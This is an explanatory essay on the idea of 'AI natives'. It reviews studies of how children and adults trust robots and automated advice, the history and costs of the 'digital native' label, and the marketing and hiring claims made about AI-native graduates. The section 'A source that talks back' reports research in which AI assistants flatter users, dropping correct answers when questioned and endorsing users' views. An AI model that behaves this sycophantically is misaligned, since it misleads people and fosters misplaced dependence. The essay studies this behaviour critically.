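Younger members of Gen Z are somewhat less worried than older ones about AI's effect on learning. Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 74 per cent of those still at school thought AI designed to speed up tasks was likely to make learning harder in future, compared with 83 per cent of Gen Z adults. This difference could be an early sign of AI natives, but it could equally be an age effect, since the adults have finished school and may see more clearly what they learned there.

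Trusting AI is also different from feeling able to use it. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society, at 48 per cent, but the most confident in their ability to use chatbots. Among chatbot users, about 47 per cent of those under 30 were very or extremely confident, compared with 26 per cent of those aged 65 and over. This confidence could make young people's trust less well calibrated if it leads them to check chatbots' answers less, as overconfidence may do when students judge websites. Pew did not test whether young people checked the answers they received.

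### When a robot and a person disagree

Psychologists have studied how young children choose whom to believe for more than twenty years, at first using people as the informants. In these experiments, a child watches two people name familiar objects, one correctly and the other incorrectly. Each person then gives a different made-up name to an object the child has never seen, and the child decides which name is right. In *Preschoolers Mistrust Ignorant and Inaccurate Speakers*, Koenig and Harris (2005) found that four-year-olds tended to believe the person who had been right before.

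In *People Do Not Always Know Best* (2023), Baumann, Goldman and colleagues tested whether children would trust an accurate robot over an inaccurate person. A small humanoid robot named familiar things correctly, while a person called a car a book. Five-year-olds then tended to believe the robot about unfamiliar objects, while three-year-olds showed no preference. The results were similar with a robot shaped like a truck, so the five-year-olds were not simply drawn to a friendly face.

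Li and Yow (2023) tested preschool children in Singapore, some with a robot that made mistakes and others with a person who did. Children trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate person. Younger children believed a person who had been wrong more than they believed a robot that had been wrong, but older children did not. In *When Is It Right for a Robot to Be Wrong?*, however, Stower and colleagues (2024) found that children aged three to six preferred a robot to a person when the two had been equally reliable.

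Researchers disagree about whether small children favour people or machines, but by about five, children often abandon a source that makes obvious mistakes. The four-year-olds in Koenig and Harris's experiments, now in their mid-twenties, chose between people in much the same way that more recent children choose between people and robots. This is strong evidence that the skill of judging sources comes with development rather than from growing up with AI, and that a three-year-old's gullibility doesn't show what her generation will be like.

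Older children can still give in to pressure from machines. In *Children Conform, Adults Resist* (2018), Vollmer and colleagues asked people to say which of several lines matched another in length, a task easy to do alone. Sometimes three small robots answered first and all gave the same wrong answer. Children aged seven to nine got 87 per cent right alone but 75 per cent with the robots, and about three-quarters of their wrong answers matched the robots'. Adults did not follow the robots, although they did follow other people.

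The children could see the lines clearly, so ignorance can't explain their mistakes. Perhaps they doubted what they saw, or didn't want to contradict a group. The experiment took place years before ChatGPT, so chatbots didn't create children's deference to machines.

All these experiments used robots and simple facts, and a chatbot's mistakes are seldom as obvious as calling a car a book. The closest work on chatbots is more informal. For *If anybody finds out you are in BIG TROUBLE* (2025), Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues held three one-hour sessions in 2024 with each of two American classes, 37 children aged nine and ten in all. The children tried AI helpers for homework, cooking and other activities, then made up their own criteria for judging the helpers.

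Many of the children in the study were wary of relying on AI. One girl, Sophie, said that people who did so would "get dumb because you have no practice". Others thought it could lead to expulsion from school or death by starvation. But they often assumed that the AI would be right. One boy predicted that a pupil who used it would get most of his homework right and then fail his tests without it. As Dangol and colleagues point out, a child can fear depending on AI and still take its accuracy for granted. A survey that asked these children whether they worried about AI would have made them look more critical than they were.

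The children listed accuracy among their criteria, and several wanted the AI to explain steps instead of giving the answer. But the study included no planted mistakes to test who would notice them, and no older group for comparison.

### Who follows wrong advice

Researchers have measured reliance more directly in adults by giving them advice that is deliberately wrong some of the time. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, for example, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms by how suspicious they looked, while showing them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system.

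| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| A lot | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right, but when they were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced. Even the most experienced were still wrong more than half the time. A study that used only correct suggestions would have missed this difference, as a survey would miss the difference between groups A and B.

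Experience here means years of reading X-rays, not of using AI. The distinction matters for children, who may have used chatbots as often as their parents have but know less about nearly everything they ask about. If knowledge of the subject is what protects people, children will be easier to mislead because they are young, and should become harder to mislead as they learn. That would be an age effect, unless relying on AI keeps them from learning.

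Older people can be more likely than younger people to rely too much on automation, although people usually expect the opposite. In *Age Differences in Trust and Reliance of a Medication Management System*, Ho, Wheatley and Scialfa (2005) had younger and older adults manage a simulated medication schedule with an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. The older adults trusted the aid more, relied on it more and were worse at noticing when it failed.

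The result may not apply to people who are old today. The older adults of 2005 had started using computers late in life and had less confidence in their own performance. The task also required them to keep track of two things at once, which becomes harder with age. Neither experiment shows that birth year matters, but together they suggest that people tend to follow a machine's mistakes when they can't easily check its answer, either because they are novices or because they have too much else to attend to.

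### A source that talks back

The best reason to expect something new is that a chatbot holds a conversation. It replies to each person in a friendly tone and may adjust what it writes to suit their opinions, whereas a website shows everyone the same page.

People respond socially to computers even when little encourages them to. In *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999), Nass, Moon and Carney had people use a computer and then evaluate its performance. People gave it better marks when that computer itself asked for the evaluation than when a different computer did, as if out of politeness. The participants were adults in the 1990s, using machines that displayed plain text. So young people are not the only ones who behave socially towards computers, though a fluent chatbot gives people far more to respond to.

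Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is a more serious worry than friendliness. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that five AI assistants often abandoned correct answers when a user questioned them. Someone who doubts a website can look for another one, but asking a sycophantic chatbot whether it is sure is a poor check, because it may apologize and give a worse answer. The models in that study are now old, and companies have since worked on the problem.

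*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 11 AI models tested endorsed users' behaviour about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with some 1,600 people, those who received agreeable AI replies about a personal conflict became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also trusted the agreeable AI more and were more willing to use it again.

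This is the kind of badly calibrated trust that group A has, because people trusted the system more for a reason unrelated to its accuracy. A search engine can also lead people to pages that agree with them, but they usually see some that disagree, which suggests there is something to check. A chatbot can give an answer without showing any disagreement. Many people seem to know that its answers are hard to check. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), only 20 per cent of American adults said it was easy to verify whether information from AI was accurate.

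On the other hand, a reader can ask a chatbot, unlike a website, to explain a sentence she doubts, give its sources or make the best case against its own answer. Companies can also train chatbots to disagree. Not every child finds chatbots convincing as company, either. In the classes that Dangol and colleagues visited, one girl thought the AI was "almost like a real person", while another pupil found it emotionless.

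The case for a new kind of misplaced trust is therefore fairly good, but it concerns everyone who talks to chatbots. The people misled in Cheng and colleagues' study were adults. Children may be more vulnerable, since Vollmer's team found that they gave in to robots that adults resisted, but that vulnerability existed before chatbots. Children now meet a talkative, agreeable machine at that age, and nobody knows whether they will learn to doubt it as they grow up.

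Researchers could get part of the answer by repeating Vollmer's experiment in the 2030s, with adults as well as with children who have talked to machines since they were small.

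## Marketing, press and policy: how the idea spread and what it cost

The phrase "digital native" spread much faster than research on the people it described. Teachers, journalists and companies repeated it because it seemed obviously true or was useful to them. Market researchers, employers and a payments company now use "AI native" in much the same way, mostly to describe people who were already at school or university when ChatGPT appeared.

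### Counting mentions

In March 2009 Helsper and Eynon searched for "digital native" to find out who was using the term.

| Where they searched | Period | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Google, worldwide | Previous year | 17,400 |
| Google, British websites | Previous year | 910 |
| English-language newspapers worldwide | Previous year | 114 |
| British newspapers | Previous year | 48 |
| Scopus | All years | 12 |
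| Web of Science | All years | 2 |

They concluded that the term was popular but had received little academic research. They were right, though the difference was smaller than the table suggests. Google and newspaper archives search the full text, while Scopus and Web of Science, two indexes of academic publications, mainly search titles, abstracts and keywords. Searches of these indexes would miss an article that discussed digital natives at length but used another term in its abstract.

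In September 2017, Judd searched the full text of academic work on Google Scholar and found 40,400 results for "digital natives" (*The rise and fall (?) of the digital natives*, 2018). By then, 18,400 works had cited Prensky's first essay, compared with 2,749 for the review by Bennett and colleagues, the most cited criticism of the idea. Many of those who cited Prensky disagreed with him, so these figures measure how much attention the idea received, not how widely it was believed.

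Judd, who had worked on some of the Australian surveys that contradicted Prensky, also read 444 articles in four leading journals of educational technology. The number that mentioned digital natives or similar terms fell after 2011, following a run of critical studies. The share of articles that criticised the idea did not clearly rise, so specialists seem to have dropped the phrase more than argued against it. Use of the phrase in academic writing as a whole kept growing for several more years.

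Judd collected examples of how people in other fields used the phrase, but he did not check this systematically. A 2015 article suggested that perhaps digital natives "simply do not have the problems" that older generations can be expected to have. Such claims can gain authority without evidence. If one author cites Prensky and a second cites the first, a reader sees two references even though no one has tested the claim. Bennett and Maton called this a "certainty-complacency spiral".

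Public interest also lasted for years, even though the idea had failed most of its tests. Google searches for "digital natives" peaked in early 2010 and began a slow decline around 2014. In 2020, Eynon wrote in *The myth of the digital native* that the idea "grows stronger year by year", but the search data she cites show only that interest had not fallen much since about 2005.

### Panic, profit and common sense

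Bennett and colleagues compared the debate to a moral panic. The sociologist Stanley Cohen used this term for cases where the news media portray a group, often young people, as a threat to society's values and magnify the threat with sensational language. The term describes how people discuss an issue, whether or not anyone is actually panicking.

They recognised the pattern in Prensky's talk of a "singularity", in the familiar anecdotes and in the calls for urgent change. They also noticed that advocates divided the new generation from all earlier ones, learners from teachers, and believers from doubters. Prensky called teachers who did not change "lazy" and "ineffective", and other writers described doubters as being in denial. An advocate could then treat a teacher's request for evidence as another sign that she was out of touch.

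The comparison with a moral panic fits the tone of the debate better than its content. In a typical moral panic the young are the threat, but Prensky admired the young and blamed their teachers. Judd adds that mentions of digital natives and millennials multiplied after 2008, while concern about rebuilding education around students' supposed preferences seemed to fall. Perhaps Bennett and colleagues had overstated the panic, or perhaps research like theirs had calmed it. Either way, their point about the camps holds, because people will ask fewer questions if they expect to be called lazy for asking.

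The studies that Bennett and colleagues reviewed showed little sign of the crisis. Pupils complained about restrictions on using the internet at school, but they mostly accepted them and were not turning away from education.

Selwyn suspected in *The digital native* (2009) that people used the label less to describe the young than to gain some control over the digital future. For example, someone who calls pupils digital natives may be arguing that schools should buy tablets. Eynon thinks technology companies benefited most, because the idea encouraged parents to buy devices for homework and made technology look like a solution to wider social problems. Prensky also had an interest, since he recommended teaching with computer games and his company made them.

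Prensky's financial interest is a reason to check his claim, but it does not make the claim false. He may have gone into learning games because he believed in them. His interest also does not explain why so many teachers, who had nothing to sell, agreed with him. Judd suggests that many had met students who seemed to fit the description. A teacher will remember the pupil who fixed the projector, but may never find out that the rest of the class did not know how.

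Eynon also sees some merit in the idea. Young people did use the internet more than older people, and for most of them technology was part of a shared culture. Researchers had paid little attention to children's own experiences before the 1960s, so she welcomes anything that makes adults take an interest in what young people do with technology.

### Who paid for it

Eynon's main complaint is that the idea gave adults a reason to step back. Many parents and teachers felt they had nothing to offer and treated young people as the experts. Prensky's metaphor encourages this because it casts adults as immigrants who never quite lose their accent. But a teacher who can't edit a video may still know better than her pupils when a website is trying to sell them something. Selwyn likewise objected to reducing teachers to guides, since pupils who direct their own learning can't know what they have missed.

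According to Eynon, schools in some places did not teach the full range of digital skills because they could assume that digital natives had them. This matters most for poorer pupils. A girl whose mother is a programmer can learn at home what her school leaves out, but a classmate with a shared phone and nobody to ask can't, and may also struggle with homework set online. Young people like this classmate also missed out on youth services as these moved to the internet. Policymakers who pictured a whole generation of experts could overlook them until schools closed during the pandemic, when many people were shocked at how many pupils could not work online.

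Eynon thinks the idea mainly harmed young people who were already disadvantaged and did not directly harm the majority. In her view, giving disadvantaged young people laptops would not be enough, because their families may also lack money for food or heating.

Surveys in many countries show that poorer young people have worse devices and connections, less help at home and weaker skills. A 2017–2019 survey of more than 25,000 children in 19 European countries found that children everywhere were fairly good at operating technology, but their skills in finding information and creating things varied much more. It also found that children tended to tell friends or parents, rather than teachers, about bad online experiences.

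The claim that the phrase "digital native" caused any of this is an inference. Poor families had worse computers before Prensky wrote about digital natives, and schools leave things out for many reasons, including a lack of time and trained teachers. Eynon cites no comparison between schools whose staff believed in digital natives and those whose staff did not. The curricula in ICILS also show that the neglect was not universal by 2023. The inference is still plausible, because the belief gives a busy school an excuse to do nothing, but nobody knows how large the effect was.

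### Telling teenagers they are experts

The label might also have changed how young people saw themselves. *Digital natives and ostrich tactics?* (Helsper, 2008) cites psychological research showing that people tend to live up to others' expectations. For example, girls who hear that girls are bad at mathematics underestimate their ability. By the same reasoning, a teenager who keeps hearing that she is a digital native might become confident, experiment more and end up more skilled, or she might be too embarrassed to ask for help when something goes wrong.

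Helsper used the term "ostrich tactic" for ignoring online problems instead of acting to stop them happening again. She looked for it in the 2007 Oxford Internet Survey, which she and Eynon also used to test Prensky's claim.

| British internet users | 14–18 | 19–25 | 26 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of kinds of bad experience online | 0.73 | 0.93 | 1.01 |
| Get spam but aren't bothered by how much | 45% | 32% | 28% |
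| Worry about unpleasant emails but have done nothing | 22% | 9% | 9% |

The bad experiences included viruses, abusive emails and fraud. The differences between age groups were not statistically significant. Teenagers were more passive than adults, as Helsper expected, but other results did not fit her explanation well. Among 14- to 17-year-olds, 71 per cent got help with the internet from family or friends, the highest share of any age group, so they were not too proud to ask for help.

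Helsper's results also count against the idea that the label made teenagers passive by making them overconfident. People who rated their own skills highly were less likely to do nothing about unpleasant emails. Once Helsper accounted for experience, education and confidence, teenagers were no longer significantly more likely than adults to do nothing about them. Teenagers did remain less bothered by spam, but Helsper acknowledges that they may not care about it.

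She said her data could not show whether the label had caused anything, and her analysis did not measure whether people had heard it. A fairly cheap experiment could settle the matter, and it would work for AI too. Researchers could tell a random half of a class that their generation has a natural gift for AI, give everyone a chatbot that sometimes makes mistakes, and count how many pupils in each half check its answers or ask the teacher.

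### Tracing the AI natives to their sources

Many people who write about AI natives are selling something to them, or to people who want to reach or hire them. Attest, a market research firm, advises brands in *The Gen Alpha Report (US edition)*. Rubin (2026), in *How Gen Z and Gen Alpha are building today’s culture*, presents research by his employer, the payments company Mastercard, into how retailers should approach young people. Cunningham (2026), in *The Class of 2026 already knows AI*, writes for Deel, a human resources company.

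Newspapers also use the label. Infinity Compliance's *The First Class of AI Natives Is Graduating. Offices Are Getting Ready* reposts a Wall Street Journal article by Allison Pohle and Roshan Fernandez. The table lists a claim from each of the four texts and the evidence offered for it.

| Text | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attest | Today's teenagers are "true AI natives" | 1,000 American parents answered questions about their 15- and 16-year-olds |
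| Rubin | Being AI native will help children born since about 2010 succeed sooner at work | None; it is a prediction |
| Infinity Compliance | The graduates of 2026 have an "innate versatility" with AI | 22% of young graduates felt "very prepared" for a job market shaped by AI |
| Cunningham | The graduates of 2026 already know AI | They mention AI on their résumés nine times as often as the graduates of 2022 did |

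Attest surveyed the parents, not the teenagers, in July 2025. It defines Generation Alpha as people born from 2010 to 2025. But anyone who was 15 or 16 that month was born between July 2008 and July 2010, so about three-quarters of these teenagers belonged to the previous generation by that definition. They were between 12 and 14 when ChatGPT came out, yet Attest describes them as the first people raised entirely in a world shaped by AI.

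According to the parents, 46 per cent of the teenagers used AI as a search engine, 44 per cent used it for schoolwork, and 39 per cent used it to make things such as images or apps. No use was reported for as many as half of them. Attest calls them "true AI natives" while discussing their interest in computer science, the most popular career choice at 19 per cent. Nearly a third of teenagers from households earning over $100,000 were interested in it, compared with 6 per cent from households earning under $50,000. Family income seems to affect that interest much more than being born into the age of AI.

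In Greenbook's *Gen Alpha vs Gen Z* (2025), Attest's head of strategic research used the same survey to argue that AI is "a natural extension of how they think and explore", though the parents had described only their children's use of it.

Mastercard surveyed about 3,500 people aged 17 to 29 and about 1,800 parents of children aged 11 to 16, in 18 markets. Rubin's only figure on AI, that 59 per cent were comfortable using it for career advice, comes from the 17-to-29 group, whom Mastercard does not call AI natives. The prediction about success at work is about the children, who have not started their careers, so it cannot be tested yet.

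The 22 per cent in the Wall Street Journal article comes from a survey of nearly 6,000 Americans by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation. It was the highest figure for any age group, but 78 per cent of young graduates still did not feel very prepared. The figure measures confidence, so it can't show that a skill is innate.

The graduates in the article had to learn how to use AI. Emma Kanjorski avoided ChatGPT for much of her degree, then worked out how to use it on dense financial reports. Tommy Lee did not explore AI in depth until a course in his last year, and he estimates that he has since spent over 800 hours on his own projects. Babson Thought & Action describes more than 140 interviews with students whom two teachers met every term for four years. The students' judgement about AI developed most quickly in internships, where mistakes had consequences. Their judgement also varied, and one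 student described classmates who were "debilitated" without AI.

Cunningham's comparison provides little evidence about skill, because the class of 2022 graduated several months before ChatGPT was released. A student may put AI on her résumé because she knows employers are looking for it, whether or not she can use it well.

### "Four times more likely"

The most precise claims come from Salesforce, which sells AI agents. In May 2026 it announced that it would hire 1,000 "AI-native" graduates and interns (Salesforce, 2026). It said that AI natives are four times more likely to use AI daily, that this lets them work three times faster than "legacy managers", and that their AI skills have been shown to raise the quality of work by 40 per cent.

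Salesforce links the first figure to a data-software company's blog post of statistics about "data transformation" challenges. It links the 40 per cent to an announcement by the accounting firm EY, whose headline says that companies are missing out on up to 40 per cent of the productivity gains from AI because of gaps in how they manage talent. That is an estimate of what companies lose, not of how much better young people's work is. Salesforce also claims that young workers bring a 15 per cent "leap" in AI readiness, and links this to a report by PwC. The link's web address contains a ChatGPT tag, which suggests that somebody at Salesforce found the report through ChatGPT.

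Salesforce had also published survey results that suggest the opposite. Thirty per cent of millennials said they thoroughly understood AI agents, compared with 22 per cent of the younger Generation Z. In the same survey, 23 per cent of middle managers and 35 per cent of senior managers used AI every day. AI natives could not be four times as likely as these senior managers to use AI daily, because that would require 140 per cent of them to do so. Salesforce may have meant other managers, but it does not say which.

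### Hiring the young, or hiring the skilled

Some employers use the label when deciding whom to hire. In *While other CEOs freeze entry-level roles, this AI founder is hiring* (Royle, 2026), Alon Chen, who runs the AI company Tastewise, says he looks for inexperienced young people because they are "almost like AI natives themselves", "born and raised in this new realm". But anyone old enough to be hired was born before chatbots were widely used. Chen's better argument is that newcomers have no old habits to unlearn, which may be true but applies equally to a fifty-year-old changing careers. Chen still wants experienced people for research and development.

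Mark Barrocas, head of the appliance maker SharkNinja, thinks young people's AI skills are more advanced than those of someone with twenty years' experience. He had recently invited two dozen students to a two-day contest to build AI tools, and such students are unlikely to be typical. His managers check on inexperienced staff every morning and evening, so that nobody goes wrong for more than a day.

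Assuming that young people are skilled with AI could harm them. ROCS (2025), a staffing firm that promotes hiring recent graduates, tells employers that "AI-native" graduates can often do work that used to need a "much more senior (and expensive) hire". If an employer wrongly believes this, a 22-year-old gets a senior person's work without the pay or the training. Older applicants who are good with AI could also lose out. Both harms are inferences, and neither has been measured yet.

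Other employers test for skill or teach it. Semafor's *The Class of 2026 is cooked* reports that the head of Newell Brands, a consumer goods company, said the company had stopped hiring people who were not proficient or fluent in AI, a policy that doesn't depend on age. The accounting firm KPMG is trying out a programme for 1,000 audit interns that focuses on problem solving and critical thinking. Even Salesforce advises employers to assess applicants for "AI fluency", which would be pointless if the whole generation had it.

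Employers may also care less about AI skill than the publicity implies. The Strada Education Foundation surveyed nearly 1,500 employers in 2026. According to Rework, they ranked critical thinking first and AI literacy last among the qualities they look for in entry-level applicants.

Rocki DeWitt, who teaches management at the University of Vermont, taught evaluative skill by having students hand in their chatbot conversations with each assignment. She marked the conversations, commenting on how students had phrased their requests, what they had left out and how they had checked the answers.

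### Alarm without evidence

Critics of the young have generalised as freely as their admirers. Selwyn quotes Andrew Keen, who in 2007 accused schoolchildren of "taking search-engine results as gospel" and called the younger generation "intellectual kleptomaniacs". Tara Brabazon complained the same year that among students "clicking replaces thinking". ICILS results later partly supported Keen, but the Dutch tests found that adults had similar trouble.

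In February 2026 Fortune ran the headline "'Students can't reason'", quoting teachers who warned of a crisis in children's ability to think. Teachers can readily see that essays have got worse, but they can less easily tell whether pupils have lost the ability to reason or have stopped trying, and their memories of earlier classes are not a reliable baseline.

Pohle and Fernandez cite a survey by the research organisation RAND in which about two-thirds of college students who used AI for homework agreed that it was harming critical thinking. This is an opinion, as is the Gallup figure of 22 per cent who felt very prepared, and it is no better evidence of decline than the Gallup figure is of skill.

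If labels do shape how young people behave, an insulting one could do more damage than a flattering one. The research Helsper cites includes evidence that people who are repeatedly told they are bad start to behave that way. She also warned that cutting young people off from technology would stop them learning from it. Some of the earlier critics nevertheless called for more blocking and filtering, and a school may well ban chatbots if it believes they are destroying its pupils' minds. Its pupils would then get no more practice at checking a chatbot's answers than pupils at a school that assumes they naturally know how. In both schools, the children with knowledgeable parents would learn to do this at home.
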